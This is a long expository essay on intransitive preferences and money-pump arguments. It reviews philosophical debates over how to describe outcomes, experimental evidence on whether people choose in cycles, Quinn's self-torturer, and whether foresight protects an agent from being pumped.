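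He illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People usually prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the options are 400 deaths for certain or a one-third chance that nobody dies, they usually prefer the gamble. The numbers are the same in both cases, but these preferences are inconsistent only if people care about nothing except how many live and die. Someone who sees a moral difference between being saved and not dying could deny that the two questions are the same, but on Mamou's proposal she would have to include that difference from the start.

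Filipović objects that Herb would pass this test too. If you asked him beforehand, he would say he cares whether the alternative to Fiat is Renault or Volkswagen. So fixing the description in advance stops people from inventing a concern after the fact, but it still allows strange concerns. A theory of consistency may not need to rule those out. Anyone who still wants to call Herb irrational will need something like Broome's judgments about reasons.

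### Selling Maurice his own weekend

A trader can still take Maurice's money after we split "home" into two outcomes. Suppose Maurice values home without cowardice at $300, Rome at $200, mountaineering at $100 and home as a coward at $0. He starts with a mountaineering trip, and the trader charges $50 per swap.

| Offer | Value to Maurice, less fees, if he refuses | If he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rome instead of mountaineering | $100 | $150 |
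| Home instead of Rome | $150 | $200 |
| Mountaineering instead of home | −$100 | −$50 |

If Maurice considers each offer on its own, he accepts all three. He ends up with the trip he started with and is $150 poorer, although his preferences among the four outcomes contain no cycle.

Broome thinks this is no evidence that Maurice is irrational. By offering him the mountain again, the trader turned a pleasant stay at home into a cowardly one. Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, which can happen to a man however rational he is. Filipović replies that the trader has no unfair advantage, such as knowing something Maurice doesn't. If money pumps are supposed to give us a reason to have transitive preferences, people with transitive preferences ought to be safe from them.

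Both of them seem to be right. Maurice's loss doesn't show that anything is wrong with him, but for the same reason, we can't use losses like his to argue that preferences among finely described outcomes must be transitive. A trader deals in things he can hand over, such as trips and tickets, and "home without having turned down a mountain" isn't one of them.

Filipović would therefore keep the descriptions of outcomes coarse and give up the idea that rationality requires transitive preferences in every kind of decision. On his view, an outcome is something a person could choose whatever the alternatives were. An outcome can still include some of its history. Stolen money and a gift of the same amount are different outcomes, because someone could offer you either one alongside anything else. Maurice can keep his cyclic preferences. If he finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the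 first one he is offered and refuse any further trades, so the trader makes no money from him. But Filipović admits that his proposal is only a sketch, and that we don't yet know which decisions require transitive preferences.

### States and moves

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist says he thinks money-pump arguments rest on a confusion about what a preference is. An arrow from A to C in a money-pump diagram might mean that a person would rather the world were in state C than in state A, or that she will move from A to C when she gets the chance.

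A person can act against one of his preferences without being inconsistent. Suppose a man hates his dull job and would love to be a doctor, but prefers even that job to being a medical student. If he can plan ahead, he will still go to medical school, because there is no other way to become a doctor.

On nostalgebraist's account, the money pump depends on treating someone's preferences between states as moves she is bound to make, from A with $10 to B with $9, to C with $8 and back to A with $7. But if she compares whole states, including the money, she can see that she would rather have stayed at A with $10. It isn't obvious what she should do instead. nostalgebraist concedes that it may be impossible to plan with cyclic preferences, and that this may be the real problem with them, but that is a different objection from saying that they cost money.

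Several commenters replied that decision theory was always about preferences over histories, not over states at a single time. One gave the example of someone who likes to wear a green shirt on weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. He keeps returning to the same shirt with less money, but he isn't being irrational.

But suppose that, for next Monday, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He has a ticket for a red shirt that day. He swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red ticket back. He will still wear red on Monday, but he has a dollar less. He didn't wear a different shirt in between, so if he cares only about money and what he wears each day, he has been pumped.

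nostalgebraist didn't accept this defense. Nobody ever has to choose between two complete histories of the world, and if we label the histories A and B, we can no longer see what happens in them. Someone whose wants changed completely from one moment to the next could then pass as perfectly rational. The commenter answered that we can group together all the histories that differ only in ways a person doesn't care about, such as all those in which he wears red on Monday and has $1,000. His choices then make a difference to which group he ends up in, and we can ask whether his preferences among the groups are cyclic.

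Steven Byrnes considers utility functions trivial once they cover things like a waiter's trips to the kitchen. He prefers to apply them to something like the state of the world at a particular future time, which is also the setting of a theorem restricted to final states.

The shirt example seems a good answer to nostalgebraist, but it works only because the swaps don't change what the tickets are worth. The swaps do change this for Maurice, since an offer of mountaineering spoils his stay at home, and the girl in the garden is paying for the moves themselves.

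### Caring how things happen

Suppose a woman pays a guide $20 to walk her up a mountain when she could have taken a free cable car. Either way, she ends up at the summit with the same view. If outcomes are only final states, she has followed a dominated strategy.

Ordinary game theory can accommodate her preferences. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, explains that game theorists usually assign utilities to complete sequences of actions, so walking up and riding up are different consequences from the start. Perea thinks some people care about even more than this. Suppose you are arguing with your friend Barbara and decide to leave the room. You might slam the door if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, and close it quietly if you think she wouldn't have. To explain this, the description of the outcome has to include what Barbara would have done if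 you had stayed. Perea lets each player have her own list of consequences, following the economist Peter Hammond, who argued that consequences should include everything the decision maker might care about.

Such a list still limits what the walker can do. If hers contains only the walk, the view and the money, she can't consistently hire the guide when the cable car is red and refuse to when it is blue. Mamou would ask her to draw up the list before she chooses. With no limit on what goes into it, she could add the color of the cable car whenever it suited her, and would be no more or less rational than the twitching robot. Broome would ask whether enjoying a walk is a good reason to pay for one, and it plainly is. He would find it harder to accept wanting to take an even number of steps as a good reason to pay the guide. Filipović would count the walk as a separate outcome because a guide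 could offer it alongside anything.

Her case is harder if she enjoys walking only because she has turned down the cable car. Suits defined games by their unnecessary obstacles, and part of her satisfaction may come from knowing there was an easier way. The value of the walk would then depend on what she rejected, as it does for Maurice's stay at home. We could test this by closing the cable car and seeing whether she still hires the guide. If she doesn't, she might be willing to help pay for repairs to the cable car, even though she never intends to ride it.

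## How human choices come to cycle, and how often they do

Maurice and Herb are fictional, so we can give them any preferences we like. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have been looking for real people who choose in circles. Sensible-sounding habits that would make someone do this are easy to think of, but people who reliably do it have been much harder to find.

### Choosing feature by feature

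Someone who gives every option an overall score and takes the highest can't have cyclic preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. But scoring is hard, because you have to decide, for example, how many extra minutes on a bus a lake view is worth. It is often easier to compare two options one feature at a time and see which does better.

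In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May had students choose between hypothetical marriage partners. A student who can't put a price on looks or intelligence might let his criteria vote, and take whichever partner wins on more of them. Suppose three candidates rank like this:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Blake | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Casey | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

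Alex beats Blake on intelligence and wealth, Blake beats Casey on intelligence and looks, and Casey beats Alex on looks and wealth. Someone who prefers whichever person wins on two of the three criteria therefore has cyclic preferences. The convinced democrat's preferences formed a cycle for the same reason, with voters in place of criteria.

Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* retells a similar example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, about renting an apartment. Apartment A has 40 square meters, a garden view and a 5-minute commute. B has 70 square meters, a view of a lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute. C has 100 square meters, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. A renter prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. Each preference sounds reasonable, but if she only counts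 the features on which one apartment is better, an extra 55 minutes of travel matters no more to her than an extra minute would.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a different shortcut. An employer might care far more about intelligence than experience, but know that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores are within three points of each other, she treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. If the gap is larger, she hires the one with the higher score.

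| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 120 | 6 |
| Beth | 123 | 4 |
| Carol | 126 | 2 |

She picks Ann over Beth and Beth over Carol, each time for experience. But she picks Carol over Ann, because Carol is six points ahead. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the second feature matters only when the first is tied, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. It is a semiorder because small differences count as ties, even though several small differences can add up to one that does not count as a tie. Mr. S. did much the same with his academic posts, ignoring a $500 difference in salary but not a $1,000 one.

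The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed another route to cycles in 1982. According to their regret theory, people choosing between two gambles think about how they will feel when they learn what the other one would have paid. A large gap hurts more than its share. Suppose someone will draw a red, white or blue ball, each equally likely, and there are three tickets:

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
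|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| C | $20 | $0 | $10 |

If she takes A over B, she will be $10 worse off on red, $10 worse off on white and $20 better off on blue. Suppose her regret grows with the square of the gap. Then the two small regrets count for 100 each and the large one she avoids counts for 400, so she takes A. By the same calculation, she takes B over C and C over A. An expected utility maximizer wouldn't care which ticket she got, because each gives her the same one-in-three chances of $0, $10 and $20. Someone who counted wins would cycle in the opposite direction, since B pays more than A on two colors out of three, as C does against B and A does against C.

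Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, worked out how general the problem is. Suppose a person prefers x to y whenever the following sum is greater than zero:

φ₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + φ₂[u₂(x) − u₂(y)] + …

Here u₁(x) is the value of x on feature 1, and the function φ₁ gives the weight of an advantage of a given size on that feature. Tversky proved that with three or more features, a person who chooses this way is sure to avoid cycles only if every φ is a straight line through zero, so that doubling an advantage always doubles its weight. In that case, she would make the same choices by scoring each option separately. With two features, the two functions only need to have the same shape, up to a change of units.

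With all three shortcuts, the weight a person gives an advantage is not proportional to its size. A person who counts wins gives every advantage the same weight, the employer ignores small advantages, and the ticket buyer gives large ones extra weight. But the theorem implies only that cycles must exist somewhere among the options a person could face, so she might never encounter one.

### Tversky's eight students

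Tversky listed May's experiment among seven that had found no significant violations of transitivity, by a standard that allows for people's everyday inconsistency. So he tried to design options that would produce violations. He used five gambles, each with a single prize. From one gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24. The students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so they could easily compare prizes but had trouble seeing small differences in the chance of winning.

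The last column shows how often one of the students chose each gamble over the one below it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Chosen over the next gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 | 75% |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 | 85% |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 | 80% |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 | 85% |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 | – |

When choosing between neighboring gambles, this student usually took the one with the bigger prize. But between a and e, the student took e, which had better odds, 85% of the time.

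Tversky screened his subjects in a preliminary session, where he asked 18 Harvard undergraduates about each pair three times. He kept the eight who preferred the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs but preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

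Six of the eight students had cycles in what they chose most often, and by Tversky's calculations the cycles were statistically significant for five of them. One student explained that he chose the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they weren't. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky kept 15 of the students and adjusted the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold for ignoring a difference in intellect. Cycles appeared in 31% of all sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% expected if the students' underlying preferences were transitive. None of the students realized that their choices had formed cycles, and a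 few denied it and asked to see the records. One said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the semiorder to him, he thought it was a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky pointed out that selecting his subjects doesn't affect whether these particular people choose in cycles. But it matters a lot for estimating how common cycles are. When he gave the same gambles to another 36 students, 13 passed the preliminary test. Only 6 passed when the gaps between the odds were larger, and 8 when the gaps between the prizes were smaller.

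### How noise can look like a cycle

Anyone who answers the same question 20 times is likely to give some inconsistent answers. Tversky therefore counted someone as preferring whatever she chose more than half the time. His standard, weak stochastic transitivity, is that if she usually takes A over B and B over C, she should take A over C at least half the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, use a story to show what is wrong with this standard. Jim, a graduate student, meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. So she chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time, and Jim wonders if she is irrational.

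| Day | Closest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

The teacher's ranking on any one day has no cycle. The cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from days on which her rankings differ. A person's taste for risk might drift in a similar way during an experiment, but without a visible cause such as where the teacher has just been teaching.

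There is a better test. At any one moment, someone with a transitive ranking can prefer A to B, or B to C, or C to A, but she can't have all three preferences at once. She can have at most two. So however often she changes her mind, the long-run proportions must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

By the triangle inequality, if choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, the proportions of times someone takes A over B, B over C, and C over A can add up to at most 2. For Jim's adviser, each proportion is 2/3, so the total is exactly 2. Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. Those proportions add up to 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them, even though Bob's adviser looks more consistent than Jim's.

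The student in the table of gambles took a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% of the time, and e over a 85% of the time, for a total of 2.15, which is over the limit. But with only 20 choices per pair, the proportions in the sample will differ from the long-run ones by luck, so someone with transitive preferences could also go over. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together and got a p-value of 0.34 for this student. If the student's preferences were transitive, luck would produce a mismatch at least this large about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight students went over at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Tversky had chosen all eight because they seemed likely to cycle.

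Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already raised doubts in 1985, when they showed that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution and that only one of his violations was significant even by his own standard. Hardly anyone noticed, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as having demonstrated intransitivity or other failures of rational choice.

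They also repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, this time without screening. They raised the prizes to between $22.40 and $28 to account for inflation, and added two new sets of gambles, one with prizes like sandwiches and movie rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two broke the limits by a statistically significant amount, and we would expect two or three to do so by chance. Both came from the same student, though, so that student's preferences may really have been cyclic.

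Earlier experiments on groups, including May's, also gave little evidence of cycles. Only 4 of 107 data sets broke the limits significantly. Other researchers who looked for Tversky's pattern mostly failed to find it. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports similar results from several later replication attempts.

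However, passing the test doesn't show that someone's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gives an example in which a third of a group prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X above Y above Z. Two thirds of the group then choose X over Y, two thirds choose Y over Z, and two thirds choose X over Z. The group passes every test of this kind, although most of its members have cyclic preferences. The same could happen with one person who switches between the two cycles. So the reanalysis removes most of the evidence that Tversky's students were cycling, but it doesn't show that they weren't, and one of them described a rule that leads to cycles.

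The test also assumes that each choice is an independent draw, and Birnbaum has argued that people's choices aren't. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that he had invented his own statistics to show this, and that their false-alarm rate was unknown.

### Asking everything twice

People also make mistakes. Suppose a man ranks X above Y above Z. He always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but he finds X versus Z confusing and picks Z a third of the time. He will seem to have cyclic preferences a third of the time, always in the same direction.

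This is a problem for the best-known experiments on regret. In 1991, Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden looked at whether cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts were more common than cycles in the opposite direction. Careless mistakes alone can produce such an imbalance, as they do for the man above, whose mistakes all go one way. At first, many people took the imbalance as evidence of cyclic preferences, because they expected careless mistakes to go both ways.

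Starmer and Sugden themselves found another explanation two years later. People can react differently to a prize listed on two lines of a table, each with its own probability, than to the same prize listed once with the combined probability. Choices can therefore cycle when the layout differs from one pair of gambles to the next.

A good way to separate mistakes from preferences is to ask every question twice. The man who is confused about X and Z will contradict himself on that question 4/9 of the time, and will give cyclic answers in both rounds only 1/9 of the time. Someone who has cyclic preferences and rarely slips will usually give the same three answers both times. Birnbaum's "true and error" model uses the contradictions to estimate how often people slip on each question, and then estimates how many people have each pattern of preferences from the answers they gave. The model assumes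 that people don't change their minds between the two rounds.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had the most success in producing cycles. They got the idea for their lotteries from a puzzle in statistics. For example, a fund manager might earn a reward if her portfolio beats a rival one. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. B pays $3 million for certain. C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A five ninths of the time. So if she wants the reward, she should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

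They suspected that lotteries with a similar structure might produce cycles even when nobody was offering a reward for winning. They designed 11 sets of three and asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between them in pairs, twice, with real money at stake. One set was a control, with lotteries like those in older experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. The most effective of the new sets was this one:

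| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

In the first round, 59 of the 100 students preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Perhaps they chose Y over X because Y guaranteed £10, Z over Y for the chance of £27, and X over Z because X would probably pay £15 and Z would probably pay £5. In the second round, 60 students cycled, 18 of them in the opposite direction. Across the ten new sets, 26.5% of the answers formed cycles, compared with 6% for the control. Every student cycled at least once.

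The 51 students who contradicted themselves least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6. If these cycles were mistakes, we would expect the more careless students to have more of them.

Birnbaum reanalyzed the results with his model and found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in 3 of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51% of the students had a true cycle in the set above, and 34% and 38% in the other two. Across all 11 sets, his estimates for the more common direction averaged 18%. This direction was the opposite of the fund manager's and, according to Birnbaum, the one regret theory implies. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, replied that these results generally supported the original paper, which hadn't committed to a direction.

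I would put less weight on the 51% than on the raw count of 26 students who gave the same cyclic answers both times. Birnbaum's model fits this set badly, and the students had to rank all three lotteries between the two rounds, which may have changed their views of them.

Whatever the right number is, the cycles depended on the exact prizes. In another set of lotteries, Butler and Pogrebna changed X's lowest prize from £3 to £5 and Z's prizes from £27, £5 and £5 to £30, £3 and £3, and the number of cycles over the two rounds fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. The students' preferences also depended on which other lotteries were offered. They chose Y 35.5% of the time when the only other option was Z, but put Y first 48.5% of the time when they ranked all three. Anyone who puts Y first is ranking it above Z, so some students must have changed their minds when X appeared or between the two tasks.

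Butler and Pogrebna argue that this rules out transitive preferences that vary at random, because then adding a third option could never make anyone pick Y more often. That seems right if the variation is the same in both tasks. But a student who prefers Z to Y in one setting and Y to Z in another needn't have a fixed cycle, because she may judge lotteries differently depending on what she compares them with.

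More recent experiments suggest that a minority of people cycle. Birnbaum had 22 people answer each question in four of the sets 60 times. Most of them had transitive preferences. One had cycles in the fund manager's direction, and six others had cycles in at least one set, at least some of the time. In *Dominance and transitivity* (2023), Birnbaum later tested 220 people four times on each question, using a model in which people may slip more often in one direction than the other. He summarized the experiments leading up to this one as showing that most people satisfy transitivity, but a few systematically depart from it when the options are specially designed.

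There is decent evidence that some people have cyclic preferences that persist when they are asked again, but little evidence that this is common. Tversky's gambles, which made cycles famous, now provide hardly any support for them. Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries provide more, but they had to be searched for, and a change of a few pounds eliminated most of the cycles. These experiments also haven't shown that people would keep the same cycles after someone pointed them out.

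### The self-torturer

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote that when he found a cycle in his own preferences, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found contradictions in his beliefs. In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who could examine his cycle for as long as he liked and still not see which preference to give up.

The man is wearing a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0, which is off, to 1,000, which is agony. At regular intervals he can either leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one notch, in which case he gets $10,000. He can never turn it down. His situation is as follows:

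1. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next.
2. He would like another $10,000.
3. So at every setting, he prefers to go up a notch.
4. At 1,000, he would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

Each preference seems sensible, but together they form a cycle of 1,001 settings. If he always does what he prefers, he will end up rich and in constant agony, wishing he had never started.

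Many people have been in a milder version of his position. One more cigarette won't make a noticeable difference to a smoker's health, and one more day's delay won't noticeably worsen a toothache, but the effects add up. These real cases have other explanations, though. The smoker has a craving, and the person with the toothache may care more about avoiding the dentist today than about next month. Quinn's example is useful because it excludes these explanations. The man has no cravings, isn't impatient, and has the same preferences about the settings at the start as at the end.

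One answer is that he is wrong about some of the notches. If 0 is painless and 1,000 is agony, the feeling must change somewhere in between. Suppose 40 feels the same to him as 0, but 41 doesn't. Then he can detect a difference between 40 and 41 by comparing each with 0.

Avoiding a difference that small might not be worth $10,000. But if each notch harms him by a definite amount and the harms add up, some notch must be worse for him than losing $10,000, because otherwise he would not give up $10 million to undo all thousand of them. For example, suppose the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing 20n² dollars.

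| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 250 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 251 | $2,510,000 | $1,260,020 | $1,249,980 |
| 500 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | −$10,000,000 |

On these numbers he should stop at 250, because the next notch would cost him $20 more than it pays. He has gone too far, though he can't feel it. His preferences no longer cycle, because each setting now has a score.

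The self-torturer doesn't accept that his pain has a dollar value at each setting. When he compares 250 with 251, he finds the same pain and $10,000 more. Insisting that he must be wrong because the dollar values have to add up assumes an answer to the question we were investigating, which is whether a person's comparisons have to add up. The pain could also be vague, so that there is no fact about its exact dollar value.

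Quinn argued that the man should be a resolute chooser, who picks a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then sticks to it. If he plans to stop at 250, he will get $2.5 million and a level of pain he can live with, which is much better than what he would get by following his preferences. But when he reaches 250, he will still prefer 251. He will have learned nothing new, and the extra notch won't feel any worse. It is hard to explain why his plan should bind him when a plan to stop at 251 would have been just as reasonable.

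The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou thinks there need not be anything wrong with the self-torturer's preferences, and that the mistake is to assume he should always act on them. *Preferences* (Thoma 2024) discusses the version of this view in Andreou's 2023 book, *Choosing Well*. Andreou points out that people sort options into categories, such as "great", "okay" and "terrible", as well as comparing them with each other. The self-torturer thinks some settings are good and others terrible, but the boundaries are vague and no single notch clearly takes him from one category to the next, so he can prefer each notch to the one before.

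On Andreou's account, rationality applies to a whole series of choices as well as to each one. Unless something unexpected happens, a person shouldn't make a series of choices that leaves her in a worse category than she could have reached. The man can therefore keep his cyclic preferences, but at some point he has to turn down a notch that he would prefer to take.

Thoma agrees that we may have to judge a series as a whole, but objects that we can then get the same result without the categories. She borrows a rule from the theory of tournaments. One option covers another if the chooser prefers it both to the other and to everything the other beats. The rule is never to end up with an option covered by one he could have had.

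He prefers setting 100, with $1 million, to setting 1,000, with $10 million. He also prefers 100 to any setting to which he prefers 1,000, such as 999. So 100 covers 1,000, and the rule forbids him to end up at 1,000. The rule also forbids the usual result of a money pump, in which the victim ends up with A minus a dollar. She could have had A, which is better and does at least as well against the other options in her cycle.

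This rule refers only to preferences, so people who think rationality is just a matter of serving one's preferences can accept it. But they have to give up the common view that rationality applies only to one moment at a time. Like Andreou's account, the rule doesn't determine exactly where the man should stop, because more than one setting will be left uncovered.

Thoma doesn't treat preferences as the final standard either. We usually form a preference between two options after considering the reasons for and against each, and we can get this wrong. The self-torturer's preference for the next notch is a conclusion he draws from his concerns about money and pain, and it might be a mistake even by his own standards. She suspects that this counts against Andreou's categories too, since "good" and "terrible" are also conclusions about a mixture of money and pain.

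## Whether someone who sees the trades coming can be pumped

Nobody warned Mr. S. that the department head would keep offering him deals, so he could blame his loss on surprise. The self-torturer knows from the start that he will get a thousand offers, and a convincing money pump has to work on someone that well informed.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes Jones, who prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of vanilla. A seller, Mr. Whippee, tells her in advance that he will offer to swap her vanilla for strawberry, then the strawberry for chocolate, then the chocolate for vanilla. If each swap costs $1 and Jones accepts all three, she gets her vanilla back and is $3 poorer.

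The argument that her preferences are irrational has four premises:

1. Jones will pay a little for what she prefers.
2. She takes each trade as it comes.
3. What it is rational to do at any point depends only on what can still happen.
4. If a trader can exploit someone because of her preferences, those preferences are irrational.

Philosophers have denied all four.

### Paying a dollar for strawberry

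Jones could protect herself by never paying for a swap. She might still trade in a cycle, but she would lose nothing by it. To rule this out, Gustafsson assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so she would give up something, perhaps very little, to get it. This can be anything she cares about, such as a few minutes of her time.

A miser might like strawberry more than vanilla when they cost the same, but refuse to give up a cent for any flavor. Mr. Whippee can't get money out of her, but he could make her walk to the far end of the parking lot for each swap. She is safe only if she cares less about flavor than about anything he could demand in exchange.

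A bigger assumption is that Jones will keep paying the same price. Dougherty notes that if she could name a new price each round, she could pay $1, then 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on, and never lose more than $2 in total. Mr. Whippee can ruin her only if he holds her to her first price and she wants strawberry as much with her last dollar as with her first. But one round is enough for the argument, because after it she has paid to get back the ice cream she started with.

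### Where Jones stops

In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone in Jones's position can consider the trades as a package. Each swap may be worth a dollar to her, but it doesn't follow that all three together are worth $3. She can see that together they get her nothing, so she can refuse them.

When Jones makes a plan, she also has to predict whether she will follow it. Suppose she would be happy to end up with chocolate, so she plans to accept two swaps and then stop. Once she has the chocolate, she will prefer vanilla, even if it costs another dollar, so she will take the third swap.

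The usual method is backward induction. Jones starts with the last choice she could face and works out what she would do there. She takes that as given when working out the choice before it, and so on back to the first.

| Offer | If she accepts, she ends up with | If she refuses, she ends up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: vanilla for her chocolate | Vanilla, $3 poorer | Chocolate, $2 poorer | Accept |
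| Second: chocolate for her strawberry | Vanilla, $3 poorer | Strawberry, $1 poorer | Refuse |
| First: strawberry for her vanilla | Strawberry, $1 poorer | Vanilla, no loss | Accept |

So Jones swaps her vanilla for strawberry and then turns down the chocolate. She prefers chocolate to strawberry, but she knows that if she took it she would keep trading. She has made an ordinary purchase, paying a dollar for a flavor she prefers to the one she had.

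Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that backward induction protects Jones from every pump of this kind, however many options are in the cycle and however many rounds the trader has planned. If she accepts the first trade, she knows how things will end, so she must prefer that ending to what she already has. Schick was right that foresight stops the pump, although Jones stops it by accepting one trade rather than refusing them all.

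### A trader who keeps coming back

Jones's escape depends on Mr. Whippee leaving when she says no. In 1997, Rabinowicz discovered what happens if he doesn't. Suppose Mr. Whippee will make exactly three offers, and if Jones refuses one, he will make the same offer again next time. What she ends up with then depends only on how many offers she accepts:

| Offers accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Vanilla, no loss |
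| 1 | Strawberry, $1 poorer |
| 2 | Chocolate, $2 poorer |
| 3 | Vanilla, $3 poorer |

She reasons backward again. At the last offer, she will accept whatever flavor Mr. Whippee proposes, because she will prefer it to the one she has and no more offers will follow.

At the second offer, she knows she will accept the last one. If she has already swapped once, she will make three swaps in total if she accepts and two if she declines. She prefers vanilla at $3 to chocolate at $2, so she accepts. If she hasn't swapped yet, the totals are two and one. She prefers chocolate at $2 to strawberry at $1, so she also accepts.

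At the first offer, she knows she will accept the other two, so she is choosing between three swaps and two. She accepts, and ends up with the vanilla she started with and $3 less, even though she foresaw every trade.

Refusing an offer no longer lets her keep the vanilla. She ends up with the flavor one place earlier in the cycle than if she had accepted, and she always prefers the next one. Rabinowicz proves that she will accept every offer, however many there are, as long as the fee never outweighs her preference for the next flavor.

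The weak point is that Jones must trust herself to choose well even after a mistake. She accepts the first offer because of what she predicts she would do after refusing it. But by her own reasoning, refusing it would be a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake might expect to make another.

Gustafsson shows how such doubts could keep Jones from being pumped. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the other two and be left with strawberry. If she refused the first offer, she would accept the other two and get chocolate. She should then refuse the first offer. The foolish choices she expects would come only after she had mistakenly accepted it, so a rational person could expect them of herself.

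Rabinowicz thinks that in a short series, someone who starts out firmly convinced she will follow backward induction could dismiss one lapse as a fluke. Dougherty replies that not everyone is so confident, and that two refusals in a row would be hard to dismiss. He also accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking that some choices in the middle of the series come after a mistake. That seems unfair, because the remark he quotes is about the ordinary pump, where only the last choice comes after a mistake. But he is right about the pump with repeated offers.

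### Paying at the first step

Gustafsson avoids the problem by arranging the offers so that any deal Jones accepts is the last. She starts with her vanilla, and Mr. Whippee makes these offers in order until she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps her vanilla.
2. She swaps her vanilla for chocolate, free of charge.
3. She swaps her vanilla for strawberry, free of charge.

She would take the strawberry at the third offer, since she prefers it to vanilla. So at the second offer she is choosing between chocolate and strawberry, and she would take the chocolate. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between paying $1 for vanilla and ending up with chocolate. She prefers vanilla enough to give Mr. Whippee a dollar for the ice cream she is already holding.

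This time Jones doesn't need to trust herself after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without making one. She would then take the strawberry, so she should have taken the chocolate at the second offer, and declining it was a mistake after all. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without making a mistake. She would take the chocolate, so she should have paid the dollar. Refusing to pay is therefore a mistake whatever she might do afterward.

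Mr. Whippee can raise the price by adding more offers at the beginning. Suppose Jones will pay a dollar for the next flavor no matter how much she has already lost. She would then prefer strawberry at $2 to vanilla at $1, chocolate at $3 to strawberry at $2, and vanilla at $4 to chocolate at $3. If he makes those offers first, starting with the most expensive, she pays $4 for her own vanilla. Gustafsson describes a version in which the victim pays over $1,000,000.

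A cautious Jones might adopt a rule of self-regulation. If she can help it, she never makes a choice that could lead to a result she would have ruled out at the start. She would have ruled out paying for her own vanilla, so she refuses to pay and ends up with the chocolate.

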